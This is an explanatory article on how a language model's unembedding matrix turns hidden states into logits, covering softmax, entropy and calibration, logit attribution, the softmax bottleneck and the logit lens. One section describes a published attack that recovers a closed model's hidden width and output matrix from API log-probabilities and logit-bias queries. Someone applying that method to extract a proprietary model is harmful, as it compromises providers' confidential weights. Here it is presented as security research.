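# The unembedding matrix, the logit lens, and what logits reveal about a language model's confidence

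## What a language model computes before it picks a token

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer passes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and then through a final matrix called the unembedding matrix (W_U) or "language-model head". This matrix turns the network's internal vector into one score for each entry in a fixed list of words and word fragments.

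Researchers ask what they can decode from a model's internal vectors using the unembedding matrix, W_U, including vectors from the middle layers, which W_U was not trained to decode. They also ask whether confidence, in the form of a high score or a wide gap between two scores, means that the model is likely to be right. Both questions depend on the details of the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into one set of next-token probabilities. We can use the prompt "The capital of France is" as an example.

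### From text to vectors

Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, and punctuation marks) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The network receives these numbers, not letters. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often use for this kind of work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words usually get one token each, so the prompt about France comes to five tokens, the same count that *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives for "The capital of Germany is". Rarer words are split into several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model, needs four for "Colosseum".

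A language model chooses each token from a finite list, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different continuations of twenty tokens. Instead of scoring whole continuations, the model scores the 50,000 candidates for the next position, then does the same for the position after that.

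Each token number selects one row of an embedding matrix, a table with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. In the largest GPT-2, these vectors have 1,600 components, according to the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The selected row (to which GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position) is the first hidden state, h_0. A hidden state is the vector that a transformer holds at one token position after a given layer, so h_l comes after layer l and h_L after the last layer. Every position has its own hidden state, and the model uses the one at the final token, "is", to predict the next word.

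At the start this vector contains no information about France. The token "is" in fifth place has the same h_0 in the prompt about France as in the prompt about Germany. The layers have to change the two vectors differently, so that by the last layer they favour different cities.

### Layers that add

Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, small units that move information between positions. A head at position i compares its own position with each earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights a_ij that sum to one, and adds a weighted sum to the hidden state:

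head output at i = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij · W_O W_V h_j

The weights determine which positions the head copies from, and the product of the head's matrices W_V and W_O determines what it copies. The sum runs only over j ≤ i because a position has no access to later tokens. In a toy calculation by Hydari and Iqbal on the three tokens "refund order please", the head at "please" puts weight 0.309 on the first token, 0.440 on the second and 0.251 on itself. In the prompt about France, a head that put most of its weight on "France" could copy information about the country to the position of "is".

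The second part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, and each neuron has an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out. The neuron takes the dot product of w_in with the hidden state, passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function g, and adds that multiple of w_out:

neuron output = g(w_in · h) · w_out

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the arithmetic in this form. (In modern models a normalization step rescales the hidden state before each part takes it in. The two formulas leave that out.) What matters for everything later is the verb: heads and neurons *add*. No layer replaces the hidden state. If one writes the layers out one after another, the last hidden state is a plain sum:

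h_L = h_0 + (all head outputs) + (all MLP outputs)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made this view standard in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which led many researchers to call the hidden state the "residual stream". They compare it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Each contribution stays there unless a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads do this. Many neurons also have to share the same dimensions. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have added to the hidden state outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

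### From the last vector to a choice

Before W_U comes one more rescaling, the final normalization. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean μ of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned gain γ and offset β to each component:

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β

(The sign ⊙ means component-by-component multiplication.) Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the components. Both methods scale the vector to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions, before applying the gain. The output therefore depends on the direction of h_L but, to a very good approximation, not on its overall length.

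Call the result x = norm(h_L). The unembedding matrix has one row w_v for every token v in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the dot product of that row with x:

z_v = w_v · x

This raw score is the token's logit. It can be any real number, positive or negative. (Some models add a constant for each token as well.) To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

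p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, "Paris", "Lyon", "a" and "seven", with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 after the prompt. The logits come from Hydari and Iqbal, who assign them to a customer-support agent's possible actions instead of these tokens. The exponentials of the logits are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to about 19.125, so "Paris" gets a probability of 12.182/19.125, or 63.7%. "Lyon" gets 20.2%, "a" 14.2% and "seven" 1.9%.

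Now add the same constant c to all the logits. Every exponential grows by the factor exp(c), and so does their sum, and the factor cancels:

exp(z_v + c) / Σ_u exp(z_u + c) = exp(c) · exp(z_v) / (exp(c) · Σ_u exp(z_u)) = p_v

Logits of 102.5, 101.35, 101.0 and 99.0 would give "Paris" the same 63.7%. A single logit thus has no meaning by itself as far as the output goes, and a logit of 15 can belong to a near-certain token or to a hopeless one. Only differences count. For two tokens a and b the relation is exact:

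p_a / p_b = exp(z_a − z_b)

The logit for "Paris" is 1.15 higher than the logit for "Lyon", so "Paris" is exp(1.15), or about 3.2, times as probable. This ratio is easy to overlook in a plot of raw logits.

Multiplication does change the output, since it stretches the differences. Engineers make use of this through the temperature T, a setting that divides every logit before the softmax:

p_v = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

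A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits and concentrates probability on the top token, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens. The table shows Hydari and Iqbal's probabilities for the four logits above. Its last column gives the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are and is calculated with the formula below.

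| Temperature | "Paris" | "Lyon" | "a" | "seven" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.24 |

A short piece of code outside the network, called the decoder, then picks a token. It either takes the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Some decoders first discard the unlikely tokens and draw from the rest. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the forward pass gives the same logits on every run if the weights, input and numerical conditions are fixed, and that the randomness users notice in sampled text comes from the draw. The decoder then appends the chosen token to the text, and the network runs again to score candidates for the next one.

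The finished text therefore preserves very little of what the network computed. In Hugging Face's *Next token prediction with GPT*, GPT-2 assigns a probability of 39.71% to " three" after "One, two,". Someone who reads only "One, two, three" can't tell that plain sampling would have produced something else about six times in ten.

### Entropy and calibration

"Confidence" in this field can describe either one distribution or a long record of predictions, so a separate word for each meaning is helpful.

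Entropy belongs to a single distribution. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

H = −Σ_v p_v ln p_v

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. That maximum is 1.39 nats for the four-token example and about 10.8 nats for GPT-2's full vocabulary. Anyone with access to the logits can compute the entropy without knowing the right answer or whether one exists.

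Calibration is the match between stated probability and frequency of being right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value q between 0 and 1,

P(the prediction is right, given that the model assigned it probability q) = q

so that of all the predictions to which it gives 70%, 70% turn out right. One cannot see calibration in a single forward pass. It takes many predictions and an answer key, and how well real models do is an empirical matter with a literature of its own. The two properties come apart easily. A model whose entropy is close to zero on every question, and which gets half of them wrong, is very confident and very badly calibrated. Temperature makes the same point from another side, because it changes every stated probability and leaves the top-ranked token where it was: under greedy decoding the model makes exactly the same mistakes as before, with different numbers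 attached to them.

The probabilities in this example are for the next *token*, and "a" is a good way to continue "The capital of France is" (a large city, a popular destination). The 14.2% on "a" therefore doesn't reflect doubt about which city is the capital, though the 20.2% on "Lyon" might. For the German version of the prompt, *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* suggests that most of the probability would be on "Berlin", much less on "Bonn" and less still on "Paris". The runner-up there reflects the fact that Bonn was the seat of government of West Germany. A low top probability can thus come from ignorance or from a choice of phrasing, and the entropy formula doesn't distinguish between them.

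### An unfinished sum

The calculation so far uses h_L, the sum after the last layer, but it also works on the sum after an earlier layer. In a 48-layer model, for example, the vector after layer 20, h_20, is the sum of the embedding and everything the first 20 layers added. It has the same number of dimensions as h_L, so we can normalize it, multiply it by W_U and apply softmax to get a valid probability distribution over the vocabulary. This is the distribution the model would produce if the remaining 28 layers added nothing.

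*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) concludes from the additive picture that the hidden state at any layer can be treated as though it were the output of the last layer. The paper also cites observations that the last layers often barely change the hidden state, in which case the late partial sums should give nearly the final answer. The logit lens is a procedure that tries to answer a question Lincroft and colleagues phrase for beginners as what the model would choose if it had to commit to a prediction at this layer.

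Matching dimensions guarantee only that the multiplication is possible. Ordinary training applies W_U only to the last hidden state, so no part of the training objective directly rewards a middle layer for producing a vector that W_U turns into sensible words. Later layers also use a middle layer's output, and much of what an early layer adds may be for them rather than for the final scores. Elhage and colleagues found some support for this. In models with large hidden states, both the embedding and unembedding vectors lie mostly within a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for information passed between layers.

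## How the unembedding matrix turns a hidden state into logits

The last step of the forward pass is short. The model rescales h_L into x and takes one dot product per token. With three dimensions and three tokens, the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Let the last hidden state be h = (3, 1, 0), and let the unembedding matrix have the rows

"Paris" = (2, 0, 0), "Rome" = (1, 1, 0), "the" = (0, 1, 0)

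The normalization here is RMSNorm without a learned gain, so it divides h by the root mean square of its components, √((9 + 1 + 0)/3) = 1.826:

x = (1.643, 0.548, 0)

The logits follow:

"Paris": 2 × 1.643 = 3.286
"Rome": 1.643 + 0.548 = 2.191
"the": 0.548

Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.715, 0.239 and 0.046.

### Normalization, gain and bias

Real models add learned parameters to this. RMSNorm in full is

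RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √((1/d) Σ_i h_i² + ε)

where γ is the gain and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the divisor above zero. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds the offset β. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that everything here except the division can move into the neighbouring matrices. Interpretability software does this routinely and calls it folding. Write n for the rescaled vector before the gain. Then

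w_v · (γ ⊙ n + β) = (γ ⊙ w_v) · n + w_v · β

so a model with rows γ ⊙ w_v and a constant w_v · β for each token gives exactly the same logits. The subtraction of the mean can move too, since centring the hidden state has the same effect on a dot product as centring the row. Only the division has to stay, because the divisor is different for every hidden state.

Folding γ into the unembedding matrix changes the matrix's rows but not the logits, so readers need to know whether γ has been folded in to interpret a claim about the length of a row or the angle between two rows.

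The constant w_v · β is a bias, added to token v's logit whatever the prompt. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) finds this bias in the heads of both GPT-2 and BERT (a 2018 Google model trained to fill in masked words), along with two more in BERT's, and studies all three in relation to word frequency. One would expect a link because, without any information about the context, the head would predict best by giving each token its share f_v of the training text. This takes logits of ln f_v plus any constant shared by all tokens, and a bias is a convenient place to store them. If one token makes up 5% of the text and another 0.0005%, their logits would need to differ by ln(10,000), or about 9.2.

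A bias term can't be the only way a model favours common tokens, though. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found that none of the open language models with RMSNorm in the survey they used had any bias terms. Such a model can still favour common tokens if its hidden states share an average component m, because w_v · m then adds a fixed amount to the logit of each token v, as a bias would.

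### Tied embeddings and capped logits

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the vector that represents a token at the input is also its row in W_U. These are called tied embeddings. In the smallest GPT-2, the matrix has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, about 38.6 million of the model's 124 million parameters, so a separate output matrix would make the model nearly a third larger. The saving matters less for big models, and many, including Llama 2, learn two separate (untied) matrices.

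A model with tied embedding and unembedding matrices starts out biased towards repeating the token it has just received. That token's embedding, w_v, enters the sum at h_0 and stays there unless some layer cancels it. The token's row in the unembedding matrix is the same vector, so this term adds |w_v|² to the token's logit, which can't be negative and is often large.

A few models also bend the logits after the matrix multiplication. Google's Gemma 2 (2024) applies a soft cap,

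z_v → c · tanh(z_v / c), with c = 30

which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. The order of the tokens stays the same but the gaps shrink, and they shrink most at the top: logits of 25 and 20 become 20.5 and 17.5, so a gap of 5 becomes a gap of 3. The familiar freedom to add a constant to all logits holds only after the cap. Add 10 to every logit before it and the probabilities change.

### Length and angle

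A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

z_v = w_v · x = |w_v| |x| cos θ_v

For the three tokens this gives:

| Token | Length of row | Length of x | Cosine | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 2.000 | 1.732 | 0.949 | 3.286 |
| "Rome" | 1.414 | 1.732 | 0.894 | 2.191 |
| "the" | 1.000 | 1.732 | 0.316 | 0.548 |

The length of x, |x|, is the same for every token and multiplies every gap between logits, so it acts like an inverse temperature. RMSNorm without gain fixes |x| at √d (√3 here, and 40 in a model of width 1,600), so a model can't become more confident just by making h_L longer. To change its confidence, it has to turn h_L towards the right rows of W_U, or shift length into or out of directions that barely affect the logits. With a gain, |x| varies somewhat with the direction of h_L.

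The length of a token's row affects only that token's logit. A longer row makes a positive logit larger and a negative logit more negative, so the token with the highest logit is not always the one whose row is closest in angle to x. For example, doubling the row for "Rome" to (2, 2, 0) raises its logit to 4.382, which is higher than the logit for "Paris", although x still points closer to the row for "Paris".

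What row lengths do rare tokens end up with? The training rule gives half an answer. For one prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to a row is

∂Loss/∂w_v = (p_v − y_v) x

where y_v is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Gradient descent moves the correct token's row towards x and every other row away from x, in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gave it. A token that hardly ever appears as the right answer gets almost nothing but small pushes away from typical hidden states, and those pushes fade as its probability approaches zero. All such tokens get pushed the same way, so one would expect their rows to point in similar directions. Their final length depends on where they started and on other training settings, and the formula doesn't settle it.

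The evidence about the length of rare tokens' rows in W_U is indirect. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) ranked tokens by how closely they are tied to each attention head in GPT-2 small. They projected each row of W_U onto the directions the head uses and scored the token by the length of the result. Scaling all rows to equal length first lowered the scores of the less interpretable tokens, which suggests that some of those tokens have long rows. However, the less interpretable tokens and the rare tokens only partly overlap. The researchers also found that subtracting the average row from all rows before scaling preserved statistical properties related to how probable the model makes each token.

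Subtracting the same vector from every row can change the rows' lengths without changing the probabilities, because it shifts all the logits by the same amount and softmax ignores common shifts. In the example, the average row is (1, 0.667, 0). Subtracting it changes the length of the row for "the" from 1.00 to 1.05, the row for "Paris" from 2.00 to 1.20, and the row for "Rome" from 1.41 to 0.33, so the row for "the" goes from the shortest to the second longest.

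### Splitting a logit into contributions

Since h_L is a sum of the embedding and all the head and MLP outputs, and a dot product distributes over sums, a logit splits into one term per component. If c_1, c_2, … are the components and s is the divisor in the final normalization, then with the gain folded in and the bias left aside

z_v = (w_v · c_1)/s + (w_v · c_2)/s + …

This is called direct logit attribution. "Direct" means it counts only what a component adds to the final sum, and leaves out any effect the component has by changing what later layers do.

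Suppose the hidden state in the example is the sum of (3, 0, 0) from one attention head and (0, 1, 0) from one neuron. The divisor is 1.826, so the head contributes 3/1.826 = 1.643 to the logit of "Rome" and the neuron contributes 1/1.826 = 0.548, for a total of 2.191.

Because s depends on the whole of h_L, removing a component would change it. Without the head's output, h becomes (0, 1, 0), with a root mean square of only 0.577. Normalization scales this to (0, 1.732, 0), and the logit of "Rome" is 1.732. The head's output therefore raises the logit by only 0.459, although its attribution is 1.643. Removing the neuron's output would also lower the logit by 0.459, so the two effects sum to 0.918, while the logit is 2.191. Attribution has to hold s fixed at its actual value for the components' contributions to sum to the logit.

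These attributions, however, don't correctly predict the effect of removing a component. The neuron's attribution for "Paris" is zero, yet removing the neuron would raise that logit from 3.286 to 3.464, because the neuron makes h longer and so normalization shrinks the other components' contributions. Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each attention head's attribution for the correct next token with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output and renormalized. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned a version of the model with a constant in place of the divisor, and the discrepancy was exactly zero, as the algebra requires.

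An error of half the effect is large for a method that people often treat as bookkeeping, but the error may be smaller in common use. Many researchers attribute the gap between two logits rather than a single logit, using w_a − w_b in place of w_v. When the divisor changes, a logit moves in proportion to its own size, and a gap moves in proportion to the size of the gap. GPT-2's raw logits can be large with small gaps between them, so the gap can move much less than either logit. Using the gap also removes any shift shared by all logits, which softmax ignores. For "Paris" against "Rome", the row difference is (1, −1, 0), and the head contributes +1.643 to the gap and the neuron −0.548.

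### Fewer dimensions than tokens

GPT-2 small has 50,257 logits, all computed from 768 numbers. The logits can't vary independently. In the example the row for "Rome" equals half the row for "Paris" plus the row for "the", and so for every possible x

z_Rome = ½ z_Paris + z_the

No prompt can make the first logit anything else. More generally, a matrix whose rows are the logit vectors for any number of prompts has rank at most d, the width of the hidden state. All the logit vectors therefore lie in a linear subspace of at most d dimensions within a space of V dimensions, where V is the vocabulary size.

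Yang and colleagues named the consequence the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). They consider a matrix A that holds the true log probability of every next token in every context. If d < rank(A) − 1, the model's distribution is wrong in at least one context, whatever its weights. (The −1 is there because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, which gives the model one extra dimension.) They prove this result, but present the claim that natural language gives A a high rank as a hypothesis.

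*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives an example with familiar words. Similar words get similar rows, and the rows for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form something close to a parallelogram. If it were exact, then w_king − w_man = w_queen − w_woman, so the logit gaps would be equal in every context, and

p_king · p_woman = p_queen · p_man

If a story has one king and one woman, and the next word is equally likely to be either, the model can't give both words a high probability while keeping "queen" and "man" low. With an exact parallelogram, "king" and "woman" could get at most 25% each. Real parallelograms are only approximate, so the limit is looser but still exists.

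In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested how much the limit on rank hurts real models. He used the Pythia models, an open family of 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data are public. He took about 84,000 strings from the data and counted which tokens followed each one. Then he fitted those counts with logits of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, letting the hidden vector for each string take any value. The fit came far closer to the counts than even the largest trained models did. If rank were what held these models back, an equally low-rank fit should have failed too. Izzo cautions that 84,000 strings are few beside the roughly 300 billion predictions the models make in training, and that the low-rank structure might not hold in a much larger sample.

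*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that even a width of two is enough to give the most probable token its correct probability to any precision, for any vocabulary size. With two dimensions, all the rows can be placed at different points on a circle. An x that points at one of them has its largest dot product with that row, and scaling the vectors up or down sets how much that dot product exceeds the others. However, a narrow head can't get the whole distribution right at once.

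### Tokens that can never rank first

The circle works because every row sticks out in some direction. A row that doesn't is in trouble. Add a fourth token to the example with the row (1.5, 0.5, 0), exactly midway between "Paris" and "Rome". Its logit is always the average of theirs:

z_4 = ½ (z_Paris + z_Rome)

With the x above, z_4 is 2.739, between 3.286 and 2.191. A different x could favour "Rome", but z_4 would still lie between the same two logits, so its token can at best tie with theirs. The token's probability is the geometric mean of those two tokens' probabilities, so it never exceeds one third. Greedy decoding will never pick the token unless it wins a tie-break, though sampling can.

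In general, a token can never rank first if its row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, credit this result to earlier work by Demeter and colleagues and extend it to heads with a bias. A bias can allow such a token to rank first. If the fourth token had a bias of 0.1, it would beat both "Paris" and "Rome" whenever their logits were less than 0.2 apart, and it would rank first if it also beat "the". But with a bias, the top token depends on the length of x as well as its direction, and some tokens may rank first only for values of x that no hidden state takes.

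To find such tokens, Grivas and colleagues ask for each token t whether any x satisfies

(w_i − w_t) · x + (b_i − b_t) < 0 for every other token i

This test is a linear programme, which is exact but slow, so Grivas and colleagues first try a faster search. It starts with x = w_t and, whenever another token has the highest logit, reflects x across the boundary between that token and t. Most tokens pass within a few steps, and only the remainder need the exact test. Across 7 language models and 143 translation models, they found unreachable tokens in 13, all of them translation models. These tokens were infrequent and mostly noise, so the practical risk for someone reading logits is small. High dimension probably explains why the problem is so rare. A few points can surround another in two dimensions, but in several hundred dimensions nearly every row is a corner of the hull.

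### The head in training

The same matrix also carries information backwards during training. Each prediction produces an error for every logit, V numbers in all, and multiplying them by the transpose of W_U reduces them to the d numbers that reach the hidden state. Godey and Artzi measured how much of the error this step discards in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, and found that between 95% and 99% of the error vector's length lies in directions that never reach the hidden state. They argue that this slows training for every architecture with a standard head.

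Their main experiment trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that had the same layers and differed only in the rank of the head, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss about 16 times faster. A second experiment used an artificial language in which each text is a single symbol repeated. A transformer has more than enough capacity to learn this language, but the models failed to learn it when the vocabulary was large.

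Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the measurement but disputes the inference. Lowering the head's rank also restricts which logits the model can produce, so the first experiment changes two things at once. Murugan separated them in a small model by halving only the rank of the signal sent back, leaving the logits and the head's own updates intact. Validation loss rose by 0.059, compared with 0.180 when the head had half rank in both directions. The part of the error that never reaches the hidden state is still useful because it updates W_U, and removing it from those updates raised the loss by 0.625 in an even smaller model. In the experiment with repeated symbols, each symbol in the largest vocabulary appeared some 300 times, but there were only about five independent texts per symbol, which alone could explain the failure.

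Neither side has run an experiment that settles the question. Godey and Artzi used models about a thousand times larger than Murugan's, which had 2.26 million parameters, but only Murugan isolated the effect. Nobody disputes that the compression occurs. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) takes both bottlenecks as given and adds a second path to the prediction alongside the head.

### Measuring the width of a closed model

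The rank limit means that all logit vectors lie in a space of d dimensions, so anyone who collects more than d of them can find d. This has worked on commercial products.

Carlini and colleagues sent a model many random prompts, stacked the resulting logit vectors and computed the singular values, which show how far the vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values drop almost to zero after the d-th, where d is the width of the hidden state. For an open Pythia model of width 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 small, it came at 757 instead of 768 because the model's final hidden states barely use about a dozen of the available directions.

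Commercial interfaces didn't return full logit vectors, but some returned the log probabilities of the top five tokens and let users add a bias to tokens of their choice. An attacker could boost four tokens and a fixed reference token into the top five, then subtract the known bias to get the four logits relative to the reference. Each further query gave four more. Carlini and colleagues used this method to find widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models and to extract their entire output matrices, for less than $20. They also recovered the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they agreed not to publish. The logits also revealed which normalization the models used. After the attackers subtracted the average logit vector to cancel the offset β, the logits of ada and babbage spanned one dimension fewer than the model's width, as expected with LayerNorm, which removes a dimension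 by subtracting the mean. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

### How far the outputs fix the geometry

"Entire output matrices" needs a qualification. Carlini and colleagues recovered W_U only up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix, and they prove that nobody can recover it exactly from logits alone. For any invertible matrix A,

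(W_U A⁻¹)(A x) = W_U x

so a model with the matrix W_U A⁻¹ and the final vectors Ax produces exactly the same logits as the original. In the example, let A leave the first and third components of x alone and replace the second by the sum of the first two. Then Ax = (1.643, 2.191, 0), and the rows that compensate are (2, 0, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1, 0) for "Rome" and (−1, 1, 0) for "the". The logits are 3.286, 2.191 and 0.548, as before. The angles between the rows are another matter:

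| Pair of rows | Original angle | New angle |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" and "Rome" | 45° | 90° |
| "Rome" and "the" | 45° | 45° |
| "Paris" and "the" | 90° | 135° |

The vectors for the two capitals point in similar directions in the first model and are perpendicular in the second, yet the two models produce identical outputs. Any Euclidean distance that depends on these coordinates can also differ between the models, including the distance from x to the boundary between two tokens.

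Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) offer one way out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product,

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

where C is the covariance matrix of the rows of W_U over the vocabulary. A change of coordinates alters a, b and C together, and the changes cancel, so the angles it gives are the same in both models above. The name comes from the motivation. Concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman, should have perpendicular directions, and under some further assumptions this formula delivers that.

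The formula is still one choice among several. C counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including junk tokens. Weighting tokens by frequency would give a different covariance and different angles, which would also be unaffected by changes of coordinates. The formula also needs a vocabulary much larger than the width. Applied to the three tokens of the example, in the two dimensions they occupy, it would put them all at equal distances from one another, as it would any three rows that don't lie on a line.

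The final normalization also restricts which matrices A are possible. Without gain, RMSNorm puts every x on a sphere of radius √d. Most matrices A would turn that sphere into an ellipsoid, and then Ax could no longer be the output of an RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues show that only orthogonal changes (rotations and reflections) can be carried through a whole transformer without altering its outputs. (With LayerNorm, they must also map the vector of all ones to itself or its negative.) That leaves about d²/2 unknown numbers instead of d². An attacker could in principle recover W_U up to an orthogonal matrix, but Carlini and colleagues have an efficient method only for recovering it up to a general d × d matrix. Because rotations and reflections preserve lengths and angles, the architecture does determine a Euclidean geometry, provided one folds the gain into W_U first. However, the angles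 in that geometry are not guaranteed to match similarity of meaning.

Adding the same vector to every row still leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the rows' lengths and the angles between them. It doesn't change the difference between two rows, w_a − w_b, whose dot product with x is the logit gap between the tokens. With the gain folded in, what the model computes determines the lengths of these differences and the angles between them, but not the lengths of the rows themselves or the angles between them.

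## Applying the unembedding matrix to earlier layers

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The method runs the last step of the forward pass, unembedding, on a hidden state from the middle of the network. It uses weights the model already has, so it needs no training.

### The procedure

For any layer l and any token position:

1. Take the hidden state h_l.
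2. Apply the model's final normalization, including the learned gain and offset.
3. Multiply the result by W_U to get a logit for every token.
4. Apply softmax.

In one line:

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

At the last layer this is the model's actual output. Each reading is a full distribution over the vocabulary, which is too much to look at, so researchers record a few summaries of it. The usual ones are the top token, the rank and probability of some token of interest, the entropy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final distribution and the layer's:

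KL(p_L ‖ p_l) = Σ_v p_L(v) ln(p_L(v) / p_l(v))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It grows when layer l gives little probability to tokens that the final output favours.

In the three-token example, the final hidden state (3, 1, 0) gave "Paris" a probability of 0.715, with an entropy of 0.72 nats. Suppose the hidden state one layer earlier was (2, 3, 0). Its root mean square is 2.082, so the logits are 1.92 for "Paris", 2.40 for "Rome" and 1.44 for "the", and the probabilities are 0.309, 0.500 and 0.191. "Rome" ranks first and "Paris" second. The entropy is 1.03 nats and the KL divergence is 0.36 nats. The last layer then adds (1, −2, 0), which puts "Paris" ahead.

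Ranks are popular because they can show a token rising from 20,000th to 50th place long before it reaches the top, but they can also make the method look better than it is. The 2026 post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, by a self-described beginner, measured where GPT-2 small's eventual top token ranked at each layer, over 60 prompts. At the first layer, the median rank was 43 out of 50,257, but much of this apparent early success came from the bias in GPT-2's head, which tends to be higher for common tokens (its correlation with log frequency was 0.66). With the bias removed, the median rank was 910.

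### Reading a table of layers and positions

Researchers usually show the results as a heatmap with layers on one axis and token positions on the other, as Lincroft and colleagues describe. Each cell has the top token, and its colour stands for one number, such as the probability. The entries below are invented to show the format for a 48-layer model:

| Layer | "capital" | "of" | "France" | "is" |
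|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "ize" 0.08 | "the" 0.11 | "'s" 0.06 | "not" 0.07 |
| 20 | "city" 0.14 | "the" 0.31 | "," 0.17 | "a" 0.12 |
| 36 | "of" 0.55 | "the" 0.33 | "is" 0.38 | "Paris" 0.29 |
| 48 | "of" 0.71 | "the" 0.27 | "is" 0.46 | "Paris" 0.64 |

Each column follows one position through the network, and its entries are candidates for the *next* token, so the column headed "France" should end in "is". The bottom row is the model's real output. In the column headed "of", the final top token is "the", but the text continues with "France". The lens reading at layer 20 in that column matches the model's output but not the text, so any claim about a lens's accuracy needs to specify which of the two it is measured against.

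Lincroft and colleagues warn against treating a cell as a record of what the model would have answered at that point. Later layers may displace a token that leads at layer 10, and information the model uses later may never appear as a top token.

### Leaving out the normalization

Some descriptions of the method skip step 2, the normalization. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the formula as softmax(W_U h_l). If a hidden state keeps its direction but grows from (0.3, 0.1, 0) at an early layer to (3, 1, 0) at the last, "Paris" has a probability of 0.715 at both layers with normalization. Without it, the probability rises from 0.412 to 0.876 and the entropy falls from 1.08 nats to 0.40. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth because layers keep adding to them, so a plot of unnormalized readings can show confidence rising only because of that growth in length.

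Normalizing doesn't change the order of the tokens in this example, because dividing by one number scales all the logits equally. In a real model the order can change, because the learned gain scales some components more than others. With a gain of (0.5, 2, 1), the normalized reading of (3, 1, 0) puts "Rome" first, with a logit of 1.92 to 1.64 for "Paris", while the unnormalized reading still puts "Paris" first. Someone who only wants the order can skip the division, but has to fold the gain and any centring into W_U first and multiply the offset's contribution to each logit by the divisor.

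### GPT-2 in 2020

nostalgebraist ran the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, while it processed part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The first plots cover two stretches of ten tokens and every second layer. They use hidden states after centring and rescaling but before the learned gain and offset, so they leave out the bias towards common tokens.

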